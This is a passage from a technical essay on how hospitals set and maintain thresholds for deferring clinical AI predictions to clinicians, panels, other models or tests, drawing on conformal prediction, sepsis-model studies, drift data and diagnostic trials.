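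McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave language models 750 of these questions from ten international data sets (*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*). According to AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, the models often did worse than senior residents because they were overconfident. Those models are now old, but the scoring would be a problem for newer ones too. In the example, a model that correctly answered that the new fact changed nothing would earn only half credit, because most of the panel thought otherwise. The test can therefore show that a model handles uncertainty differently from experts, but not that it handles uncertainty better.

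### What a conformal guarantee covers

A conformal method calibrated on experts' labels guarantees that its lists of diagnoses will contain the expert's label at the chosen frequency, but not that they will contain the true diagnosis that often. If the lists contain the label 90% of the time and the label is right 90% of the time, the true diagnosis could be missing from as many as 20% of the lists.

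Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured part of this gap on the same kind of skin photographs. They calibrated lists to contain the top-ranked condition 73% of the time. When they scored the same lists against all the conditions the dermatologists had named, weighted by rank, coverage was only 62%. The lists can leave out conditions that experts had named, including melanoma.

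To close the gap, Stutz and colleagues drew ten labels at random for each calibration case, in proportion to the dermatologists' weights, and computed the cut-off from all the draws. Average set coverage then reached 73%, but the average list grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. The formal guarantee is weaker, because using several draws per case doubles the permitted failure rate from 27% to 54%. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a variant that restores the full guarantee. Both guarantees concern what experts would say about a new patient, and Stutz and colleagues argue that nothing better is possible when nobody observes the true condition.

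Random label errors, by contrast, usually make set coverage too high. They make some of the model's good predictions look bad, so the cut-off becomes more lenient and the lists get longer than they need to be. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) found the same effect in numerical predictions, with intervals that were too wide and contained the true value too often. If a hospital defers every case with more than one diagnosis on the list, longer lists lead to unnecessary referrals.

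If a hospital knows the rate of random errors, it can correct for them much as it can with agreement. Suppose there are ten possible diagnoses, the expert's label is a random pick in 20% of cases, and the lists contain two diagnoses on average. A random pick is on the list 20% of the time. If the lists contain the expert's label in 76% of cases, they contain the true diagnosis in (0.76 − 0.20 × 0.20) / 0.80, or 90%, of cases. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) uses this relationship to find the cut-off that error-free labels would have given. Its method assumes that errors depend only on the true diagnosis and not on the image, so it doesn't apply to an expert who makes mistakes mainly on difficult images.

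### Waiting for the outcome

A biopsy, an operation or the later course of the illness can reveal a diagnosis that no expert could make from the first image. These outcomes are the best reference for calibrating a model beyond expert accuracy because they don't depend on the judgment of the experts it is meant to surpass. But Stutz and colleagues point out that finding a patient's actual condition would often take invasive and expensive tests.

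The largest problem is that doctors choose whom to test. Suppose a model calls 800 moles benign with 95% confidence, and 40 of them are melanomas, so it is calibrated. Doctors biopsy the 100 that worry them most and find 30 of the melanomas. The model was right about only 70% of the biopsied moles, which makes it look overconfident. If the hospital instead counts every mole without a biopsy as benign, it mislabels the other 10 melanomas, and the model seems to be right 96% of the time.

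Deferral can make this worse. If the model releases a "benign" result without a clinician's review, the patient may never see anyone who would order a biopsy, so the hospital learns outcomes mainly for deferred cases. Statisticians can give more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones, but this works only if every kind of patient has some chance of being tested. A hospital can't biopsy harmless-looking moles at random, but it could recall a random sample of patients with unreviewed "benign" results for another examination a year later.

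Treatment also changes outcomes. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have an 80% risk of getting worse without treatment, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. About 40 patients get worse, and the model looks overconfident. If the hospital recalibrates it to output 40%, doctors may decide not to treat the next 100 such patients, and about 80 of them will get worse. Labels from biopsies taken before treatment avoid this problem, but labels based on recovery don't. A patient who gets better on antibiotics may have had bacterial pneumonia or a virus that was going away anyway.

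Outcomes can take years to arrive, as in the British mammography data, and a hospital may well replace its model in that time. If the model reads images, the hospital can run the new one on the stored scans. The delay matters more for a model that questions patients, because nobody can go back and ask those patients the new model's questions.

A few hundred verified outcomes can be more informative than many more expert labels. If a hospital knows the true answers for 400 representative cases, it can measure the accuracy of a 95% accurate model to within about 2 points. With 1,000 cases labelled by the 90% accurate expert, the corrected estimate is accurate only to within 2.7 points, and only if the expert's errors are independent of the model's. If the expert also labels the 400 cases, the hospital can test that independence. She and the model should both be wrong on about 2 cases if their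 errors are independent, and on about 10 if she is wrong on half of the cases the model gets wrong.

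## Whether a threshold holds in another hospital or a later year

A hospital can use verified outcomes from 400 patients to estimate how accurate its model is on similar patients. If the hospital then opens a clinic in another town, buys a new scanner or admits a different mix of patients next winter, the same threshold could let through more errors than before or send clinicians more cases than they have time for.

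### When the disease becomes rarer

Suppose a hospital calibrates a model on a group of patients, 20% of whom have a certain disease. Four in five of the patients who score 80% have it. The hospital then uses the model in a screening clinic where only 5% of patients have the disease.

Bayes' rule can convert the score into a probability for the new clinic. A prevalence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and a score of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so the findings in a patient who scores 80% multiplied the odds by 16. In the screening clinic, prevalence is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 16 gives 16 to 19, a probability of about 46%, so a "yes" that just passes the 80% threshold is more likely to be wrong than right there.

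"No" answers become safer, because a score of 10% now means a probability of about 2%. To be at least 80% sure of every answer in the clinic, the hospital would have to raise the cut-off for "yes" to 95%, but could let the model answer "no" at any score up to 54%. If prevalence instead rose from 5% to 20%, as it might in an outbreak, a reassuring score of 10% would mean a probability of about 35%.

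This correction requires only the new prevalence, but it works only if the disease looks the same in both places. Screening often finds early disease with fainter signs, which makes the factor of 16 wrong as well.

### Other things that change

The patient mix can change even if prevalence doesn't. A referral hospital's patients often have several other illnesses, which makes the one being diagnosed harder to recognise. New equipment can change an image even if the patient hasn't changed.

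Patient records also differ between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a patient's first hour, the software needs a blood count to give a reliable score, and hospitals differ in how quickly they run one. Across four health systems, 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis before the software had a usable score.

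Clinical practice also changes what a score means. If surgeons get better at an operation, fewer patients die at every level of predicted risk.

A threshold may stop working if a vendor replaces the model without telling the hospital. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) compares two small open models on the same 2,816 exam questions in English. Qwen gave its answer a probability above 0.99 on 69% of the questions, and Jais never did. A threshold of 0.99 would therefore release most of Qwen's answers and none of Jais's. Two versions of one model would probably differ less, but the hospital would still have to test the threshold again.

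### Why the guarantees fail

The guarantee on set coverage depends on old and new cases being exchangeable, and a new scanner can break that assumption. If its images are blurrier, the model gives the right diagnosis a lower probability, and more of the new scores fall above the cut-off. If 25% of them are above it instead of 10%, the lists contain the right diagnosis only 75% of the time. Certificates from Learn then Test fail for the same reason.

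Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, measured this failure with a model that detects cancer in prostate biopsies. The system gave an answer when the conformal list had one entry and otherwise flagged the biopsy for a pathologist. On 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data, it made one error and flagged 22%.

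The researchers then trained the model on images from one brand of scanner and tested it on 449 slides that they had scanned with that brand and another. The guarantee held for images from the first brand, but for images of the same slides from the second, the error rate exceeded the permitted rate at every setting. The guarantee also failed on biopsies from two other hospitals.

Olsson and colleagues also tested the system on 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue, which pathologists find difficult too. The system flagged 80% of them, a larger share than for ordinary biopsies, and this limited its errors to three. The study reports an error rate of 2%, compared with 25% for the model without conformal prediction, but that 2% is out of all 179 biopsies. Of the 36 answers the system released, 8% were wrong, compared with about 0.2% on ordinary biopsies.

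Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics. The networks' prediction sets included the correct label less often than the target rate on images from two other clinics. They also fell short when the researchers changed only the proportions of tumour and normal images from the original clinics, so the coverage guarantee can fail even when every image comes from a clinic used in training.

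A change in the mix of patients is enough to lower set coverage, because coverage is an average over all patients. In an example from Mehrtens and colleagues, 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Lists that contain the right diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients still meet a 90% target overall. In a district where half of the patients were black, the same lists would have a set coverage of only 77%. Those figures are hypothetical, but the researchers found a similar imbalance in real photographs of skin conditions. Set coverage met its target overall and exceeded it for ordinary moles, but fell short for every other condition, including melanoma.

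### One sepsis model in many hospitals

The first version of the records company Epic's sepsis software shows how far performance can differ from what a vendor reports. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, its AUROC was only 0.63, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

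The dispute that followed was partly about the threshold and the labels. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and an AUROC of 0.63 leaves little room for a good compromise between missed cases and false alarms. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who said that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The AUROC also varied widely between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external studies.

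The second version is much better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 in the 2026 study. All four health systems had tuned it to their own past patients, but the score threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases still varied widely between them.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score that caught 60% of them | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
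| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. Michigan and Emory had similar rates of sepsis, so prevalence doesn't explain the difference. The software alerts clinicians instead of deferring to them, but either way the threshold determines which patients they look at.

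A fixed threshold can also overload clinicians within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the sepsis model's first version around each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the University of Michigan switched the alerts off. The researchers didn't measure accuracy. Some of the increase was probably appropriate, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. A fixed deferral threshold could overload clinicians in the same way.

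### Drift over the years

Performance can also change over time within one hospital system. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes models that predicted kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals. Researchers built the models on data from patients admitted in 2003 and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The models ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but increasingly overestimated the risk as kidney injury became less common.

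The calibration of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted further. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients in Great Britain and Ireland would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. Because patients' recorded risks had gone up, anyone monitoring only the scores would have concluded that surgery was becoming more dangerous.

A more recent study, *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), followed four AI systems in one Russian health organisation for 18 to 24 months. It measured calibration by a slope, which is 1 when predictions are as extreme as they should be and below 1 when they are too extreme. For a system that predicts whether inpatients will get worse, the slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. If nothing else about the calibration changed, a predicted risk of 90% at a slope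 of 0.71 would correspond to an actual risk of about 83%. The AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

This order doesn't always hold. For a system that uses scans to predict bad outcomes, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79 while the slope changed less than in the other systems. The study excluded systems whose owners had retrained them or moved their thresholds, so it shows what happens without maintenance.

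Calibration can fail between hospitals in the same way. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid cancer model on patients from another area. The AUROC stayed near 0.90, but the calibration slope was 0.304. At that slope, a predicted probability of 90% corresponds to an actual probability of only about 66%.

### Language models across languages and clinics

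Language models have the same problem, though fewer studies have examined it. In Mariya's test, when Qwen's confidence was above 0.99, 34% of its English answers and 48% of its Arabic ones were wrong, so a hospital that set this threshold on the English questions would see more errors on the Arabic ones. The two sets of questions also differ in subject and difficulty, so language may not be the cause. Qwen is a small, older model, and both error rates are too high for a hospital to accept. Testoni and Calixto found that the reliability of confidence scores on clinical questions also varies with medical specialty.

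The most encouraging result comes from epilepsy clinics in Uganda. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, had a language model predict which drugs a child's doctor would prescribe. The untrained model tended to follow Western prescribing habits, so the researchers had it write a series of prompts for itself based on its errors with 50 local patients. Its confidence in a prescription depended on how strongly its predictions under the different prompts supported that prescription.

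They then tested the system on other patients from the same group (Cohort A) and on patients from a second group, whose records had a different format and came from different clinicians (Cohort B).

| Confidence threshold | Cohort A: matched the doctor | Cohort A: coverage | Cohort B: matched the doctor | Cohort B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97% | 14% | 99% | 18% |
| 0.90 | 94% | 33% | 96% | 40% |
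| 0.85 | 86% | 56% | 92% | 56% |

The thresholds held in the second group, where the system did slightly better. Conventional models transferred much less well. For first visits when the doctor prescribed one drug, the share of cases where one of XGBoost's three suggestions was right fell from 70% to 42%, while the language model's fell from 90% to 87%.

Both groups were children at Ugandan referral centres with specialist neurologists, so the change of setting was modest. The scores also measure agreement with doctors, who may share habits or be limited by the same drug shortages. Rajesh and colleagues say that a clinic would have to set its threshold before use and check it again as its patients change.

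### Repairing the threshold

The simplest fix is to recalibrate with labelled cases from the new setting. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the coverage of their prediction sets with 1,000 images from the new clinics. But recalibration doesn't improve the ranking of answers by confidence. In Mariya's study, rescaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error, yet Qwen's confidence still separated right from wrong answers less well in Arabic (AUROC 0.65) than in English (0.73).

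**Weighted conformal prediction** reuses the old labels but gives more weight to cases from patient groups that are more common in the new hospital. Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration cases are younger patients, with set coverage of 92%, and 200 are older patients, with set coverage of 82%, for an average of 90%. If half of the new hospital's patients are older, set coverage there falls to 87%. The method weights each older patient's case by 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 and each younger patient's case by 0.50/0.80 = 0.625, then raises the cut-off until the weighted share of lists containing the right diagnosis reaches 90%.

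The hospital needs records from its new patients to calculate these weights, but not their diagnoses. Weighting reduces the information in the 1,000 cases to that of about 640 equally weighted ones. The method also assumes that patients with the same model inputs have the same chance of disease in both hospitals. If only the proportions of diagnoses have changed, the weights should depend on the diagnosis instead, and the hospital can calculate them from its past records. Neither version works if the new cases, such as images from an unfamiliar scanner, are unlike anything in the old data.

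**Group-wise thresholds** give each group of patients its own cut-off, calibrated only on that group. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) describes this as splitting the calibration set explicitly. The target then holds within each group, so it still holds when the sizes of the groups change. But the hospital has to choose the groups beforehand, and each one needs enough labelled cases. Four age bands, two sexes and 20 diagnoses make 160 groups, which would need 16,000 labelled cases at 100 per group.

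Strict targets need even more calibration cases, and a conformal guarantee of 99.9% for each group needs at least 999 per group. Olsson and colleagues used separate cut-offs for benign and cancerous biopsies at that level, but calibrated them on only 471 and 366 cases. Their one error in 794 is therefore better evidence of reliability than the nominal guarantee.

**Online adjustment** changes the cut-off after each patient. If the target is for 10% of lists to miss the right diagnosis, the hospital could raise the cut-off by 0.009 after each miss and lower it by 0.001 after each list that contained the diagnosis. These steps balance when one list in ten misses. If a change in patient mix makes misses more common, the cut-off rises and the lists get longer until the miss rate returns to 10%. The long-run miss rate reaches 10% even without exchangeability, but the rate may stay far above that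 for weeks before the cut-off has risen enough.

This method needs every patient's true diagnosis soon after the prediction, which few hospitals have. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes arrived within one to three days for the system that predicted whether inpatients would get worse, but took two to eight weeks for one that supported diagnosis in specialist clinics. With a four-week delay, a model that answers 100 questions a day would give 2,800 answers before the first correction. With selective deferral, some diagnoses may never arrive.

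### Alarms that don't wait for diagnoses

Some signs of worsening calibration appear before any diagnosis is confirmed. Kopanitsa found that calibration got worse as more of a model's inputs were missing or late, and that these gaps and delays were a better indicator than changes in patients' age or other demographics. The missing inputs were often recent vital signs or laboratory results that hadn't come back yet. The study covered only four systems in one organisation, so it can't show that the missing data caused the decline, but a hospital can count missing inputs daily at almost no expense.

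A hospital can also compare the model's recent predictions with its predictions on the calibration cases. In Olsson and colleagues' study, a standard statistical test detected the new scanner after 49 biopsies and the two new hospitals after 10 and 12. These were large changes, and subtler ones would take more cases to detect.

Another option is to watch an earlier outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking a 30-day survival model's predictions against 5-day survival. A decline in performance would be a reason to investigate before the 30-day results come in.

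An alarm shows that something has changed, but it doesn't give the new error rate or a new threshold. More alerts during the pandemic could mean sicker patients, a worse model or both. An alarm based on predictions can also miss a change in outcomes. If a better treatment halves deaths without changing anything in patients' records before surgery, the model's predicted risks of death stay the same but are now too high.

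### When the clinicians change

A rule learned from past decisions depends on how accurate clinicians were when the hospital collected its data. Suppose the model gets 75% of a certain kind of case right, and clinicians used to get 85% right, so the rule hands those cases to clinicians. If experienced staff then leave and clinicians' accuracy falls to 70%, the rule still hands the cases over, although the model would now do better. The opposite can happen if a new test makes clinicians more accurate than the model on cases that the rule still keeps from them. The model's error rate would not reveal either change.

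Clinicians' reactions to the model can also distort the monitoring data. When treatment prevents a predicted outcome, a correct warning can look wrong, as Ansari, Baur and Admon point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). The 2026 study of the sepsis software counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders, so a false alarm could look correct. The study found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

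### What a hospital would need to record

*From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. To show that a threshold still holds, a hospital would have to keep repeating the random audit of released answers. If its error budget was 5% and it found eight errors or fewer in a sample of 300 answers, it could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 5%.

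The hospital should also count errors separately for each site. If nine equally busy clinics have an error rate of 2% and a tenth has 20%, the overall rate is 3.8%, which is within the budget. The tenth clinic needs its own threshold, or a clinician should review every answer there until someone finds the cause.

The hospital could check for unannounced updates by sending the model the same few hundred stored cases every week. If the scores shifted by more than their usual random variation, that would suggest the model had changed, and the hospital could test the threshold again before releasing more answers.

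The hospital should keep comparing clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases with the accuracy of the model's answers to the same cases, which are hidden from the clinicians. Suppose clinicians were right on 80 of 100 deferred cases last year and the model on 70, but this year clinicians were right on 74 and the model on 76. The advantage of deferring those cases may have disappeared, but the samples are too small to be sure, so the hospital would need several hundred more deferred cases before changing the rule.

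## Whether a panel, another model or a test is a better recipient than one clinician

A clinician who is no more accurate than the model on the deferred cases is the wrong recipient for them, but the model may still be wrong about many of them. In the example of a thousand cases, the model was right on only 66% of the 200 it was unsure about, and deferring them to a clinician who was right on 60% made the results worse. The hospital could let the model answer anyway or look for a recipient that is right on more than 66%.

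### Several clinicians

One option is to ask several clinicians and take a majority vote. Suppose three clinicians answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

| Each clinician is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
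|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |

A majority vote is more likely to be right than a single clinician when most clinicians would judge the case correctly. On a case that misleads most clinicians, a panel is more likely to be wrong than one of its members, and such cases are probably more common among deferred cases than among ordinary ones.

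Panels also take a lot of clinicians' time. If each clinician is right 60% of the time, a panel of three is still right less often than the model, which is right 66% of the time. A panel of five is right 68.3% of the time, which gives four or five more right answers than the model over the 200 cases. That takes 1,000 readings, as many as one clinician would do by reading every case without the model.

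The table assumes that the clinicians' errors are independent. If three clinicians who are each right 80% of the time always give the same answer on half of the cases, perhaps because they learned the same rule of thumb, their majority is right 84.8% of the time instead of 89.6%.

A panel that includes the model can take fewer readings. Two clinicians who are each right 60% of the time and a model that is right 66% of the time reach 67.7% accuracy by majority vote, if their errors are independent. That is nearly as accurate as five clinicians and takes 400 readings.

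Deferring to two clinicians stops helping as the model improves. If each clinician is right 60% of the time, the odds that one is right are 1.5 to 1, and the odds that two who agree independently are right are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. A model that is right 66% of the time has odds of 1.94 to 1, so the clinicians' answer should override the model's when both disagree with it. At 75%, the model's odds are 3 to 1, so its answer should stand unless three clinicians independently agree that it is wrong (3.4 to 1).

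In 2025, Zöller and colleagues combined physicians' lists of possible diagnoses with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. These mixed panels were more accurate than single physicians, single models, groups of physicians and groups of models. The researchers attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of errors. The result may not hold for the cases a current model defers, because newer models have replaced these five and the panels judged every case rather than only those a model had handed over.

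### A second reader only where it matters

A hospital can also use the model's output to set how many people look at a case. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomized trial with more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 got a second reader.

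This reduced the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, with only slightly more false alarms. Results published in January 2026 added the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which the German mammography replay had to leave out. These occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that dropping the second reader led to many more missed cancers.

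MASAI is stronger evidence than any replay of old decisions because radiologists worked this way with real patients. But they also saw the software's score and, on suspicious images, its marks. They may have found the extra cancers more because of this advice than because of how the software chose which mammograms got a second reader. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the software cleared women by itself.

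### Choosing among experts

If the right answer depends on specialist knowledge, one suitable expert may be better than a panel. In 2023, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick extended the "learning to defer" method to handle several experts. Their network has a "defer" output for each expert, where Mozannar and Sontag's has only one, and training rewards each output when its expert got the case right.

Suppose that, for patients with a 0.66 probability of pneumonia, a general physician is right 60% of the time and a cardiologist 85% of the time. If only the general physician is available, the model should answer, because a diagnosis of pneumonia would be right 66% of the time. If the cardiologist is also available, the case should go to her. But if her time is scarce enough to carry a penalty of 0.2, her 0.85 becomes 0.65, and the model should answer.

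This requires records that are even harder to collect than those for one clinician. If a hospital has 200 deferred cases with verified answers and ten experts have each judged 20, an expert who got 60% right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 39% to 81%. Pooling experts by specialty would help, but it would ignore differences between experts in the same specialty. A rule that always picks the best expert would also overload that person and leave the others idle, so it needs a limit on how many cases each person can receive.

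### Another model

A second model is much cheaper than a second doctor. In a **cascade**, a small model handles each question first. If its confidence is low, the question goes to a larger model, and if that model's confidence is also low, the question goes to a clinician.

Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per question and the large one 10. If the small model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and passes on the other 400, the cascade costs 1,000 + 400 × 10 = 5,000 units, half as much as using the large model for everything. If the small model's confidence predicts its mistakes so poorly that it has to pass on 900 questions to keep errors down, the cascade costs 1,000 + 900 × 10 = 10,000 units, the same as using the large model for everything.

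Fanconi and van der Schaar built a cascade like this in 2025, with a human expert at the end, and tested it partly on medical exam questions. They reported that in most of their tests it was more accurate than a single model and cost less. Tang and Chen, however, cite the same work for the claim that cascading on the same confidence signal gains little. One reason to expect this is that when the small model is confidently wrong, the question never reaches the large one.

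A hospital has little reason to save money this way, since even a large model usually costs far less per question than a few minutes of a doctor's time. It could instead run an **ensemble**, in which several models answer every question and only the questions they disagree on go to a clinician.

How well that works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they agree on 81.3% of questions and are wrong on only 0.4% of those. If they share half of their errors and pick the same wrong option each time, they agree on 90% of questions and are wrong on 5.6% of those. Adding the second model cuts the error rate among released answers by a factor of more than 20 in the first case, but only roughly halves it in the second.

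Models are likely to share errors because developers train them on much of the same text, including outdated guidelines, and sometimes on one another's output. If a second model has learned the same error, it will confirm the first one's answer, just as one model can repeat its own mistake many times. A second model is more useful if it has information the first lacks, such as the patient's scans or an up-to-date drug reference.

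### A test

A test adds a fact that neither the original model nor the clinician had, whereas a panel or another model given the same record can only reinterpret it.

For example, a model puts the probability of a disease at 40%, and a test is positive for 90% of people who have the disease and negative for 90% of those who don't. Out of 100 such patients, 36 have the disease and test positive, and 6 test positive without having it. The probability of disease is therefore 36/42, or 86%, after a positive result and 4/58, or 7%, after a negative one. Without the test, the best answer for every patient is "no", which is right 60% of the time. Following the test result is right 90% of the time, slightly more often than the panel of three clinicians who are each right 80% of the time.

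The test result matters only if it can change what the doctor does. Suppose she treats when the probability of disease is above 50%. A positive result multiplies the odds by 9 and a negative one divides them by 9, so the test can change her decision only if the probability beforehand is between 10% and 90%. At 5%, even a positive result raises the probability to 32%.

Low confidence is a better reason to order a test than to ask a person. When a calibrated model is unsure of a yes-or-no answer, its probability is somewhere in the middle, where a test result is most likely to change the decision. Its uncertainty doesn't mean that a clinician would be any better at the case. The brain tumour patients whom StratCP deferred, for example, got a molecular test instead of another opinion.

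Somebody still has to choose a test and act on the result. Tests can also injure patients, and a false alarm can lead to more tests. The test in the example prevents 0.3 errors per patient, so if each error has a harm of 1, the test is worthwhile only when its own burden is below 0.3.

### A question for the patient

Asking the patient a question is often the cheapest test. MediQ (Li et al., 2024) measures whether language models can do this. The model starts with only some of the facts of a case and can ask a simulated patient for more before it answers.

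Simply telling leading models to ask questions made their answers worse. Accuracy rose by more than a fifth when a separate step estimated the model's confidence and let it answer only once that was high enough, but the models still did worse than when they had all the facts from the start. Deferral to a clinician follows the same rule, except that here low confidence leads to another question. Those models are now old, but a current model could also fail by asking about the wrong thing or stopping too soon.

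### Choosing tests one at a time

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

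The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a simulation. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and a second language model with access to the whole case reveals a finding only if the system asks for it. Each visit costs $300, and the price of each test comes from a US health system's price list.

OpenAI's o3 model alone was right in 78.6% of cases, at a cost of $7,850 per case. With MAI-DxO it was right in 79.9%, at $2,397 per case, so almost all of the benefit in this setting was the lower cost. A more expensive MAI-DxO setting reached 85.5% at $7,184. Physicians were right in 20% of cases, at $2,963 per case.

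*Science* published a peer-reviewed version of the MAI-DxO study in October 2026. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83.2% of the journal cases and physicians in 36.1%, and that in 325 emergency cases the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The physicians were generalists who worked alone with reference materials. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that such complex cases usually go to specialists or teams, and that the study included neither. The comparison therefore leaves out the human recipients a hospital would be most likely to choose.

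It is also unclear how much the simulated panel contributes. The next table combines figures from UA.News and Inc. Russia.

| Model | Cases | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Journal | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | Journal | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | Journal | 72% | almost 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | Emergency | about 85% | about 85% |

Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5 raised accuracy more than giving Gemini the panel did. With GPT-5, the panel again mainly saved money, cutting about $3,000 per case from the $8,400 that GPT-5 spent alone. On the emergency cases, the panel made no real difference to accuracy or cost. The panel's five doctors are one model in five roles. This arrangement can organise the model's knowledge and reduce spending, but all five roles share any misconceptions the model has.

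Without that restraint, models can be expensive. In the first study, o3 on its own spent 2.6 times as much as the physicians. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended were associated with 3.2 times the physicians' cost. A hospital that lets a model order tests whenever it is unsure should therefore give the model a budget.

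The simulation probably also makes tests look too helpful. When a system orders a test that the real patient never had, the language model holding the case, which knows the diagnosis, makes up a result that fits the other findings. Real tests give misleading results more often. Microsoft plans to compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions for consenting patients at a Boston hospital, who will still get their usual care.

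### When the clinician hands over to the model

A clinician can also defer to the model, deciding the cases she is sure about and leaving the rest to it. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) tried this in Iran in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*. Four radiologists with two to five years of mammography experience each read 300 cases, 60 of them with cancer. When they marked a reading as uncertain, the AI's answer replaced theirs.

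In the main comparison, sensitivity rose from 54.8% to 70.5% and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%. (The abstract reports the 91.1% for a different arrangement, which keeps the more suspicious of the two readings, but the full results report 81.5% for that arrangement.) However, the baseline seems to count an uncertain reading as an error whether or not the woman had cancer, which inflates the apparent improvement from any arrangement that replaces such readings with a definite answer.

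The study also has a second baseline, consistent with the recall rates it reports, in which the radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 67.3% and a specificity of 87.3%. Against this baseline, the gain in sensitivity shrinks to about 3 percentage points and could be due to chance.

Some of the remaining gain came from the AI's advice. For the cases the radiologists were sure about, Ahmadinejad and colleagues used the readings they made after seeing the AI's output. Those revised readings, with no handover, already had a sensitivity of 70.5% and a specificity of 86.5%. Letting the AI decide the uncertain cases therefore found no more cancers, but it raised specificity by 4.6 points. This is still useful, because it spared women false alarms on the cases the radiologists were unsure about, even though the AI alone had a specificity of only 75.4% and raised more false alarms overall than the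 radiologists did.

The test left out cases that expert radiologists had put in the "probably benign" category, so it provides little evidence about images that are hard for everyone. The arrangement also catches only errors the radiologist suspects. If she is confidently wrong, the AI may advise her but doesn't make the decision.

### Matching the recipient to the doubt

The recipients differ in what they add and in how long they take.

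| Recipient | What it adds | Cost | Delay | Who answers for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
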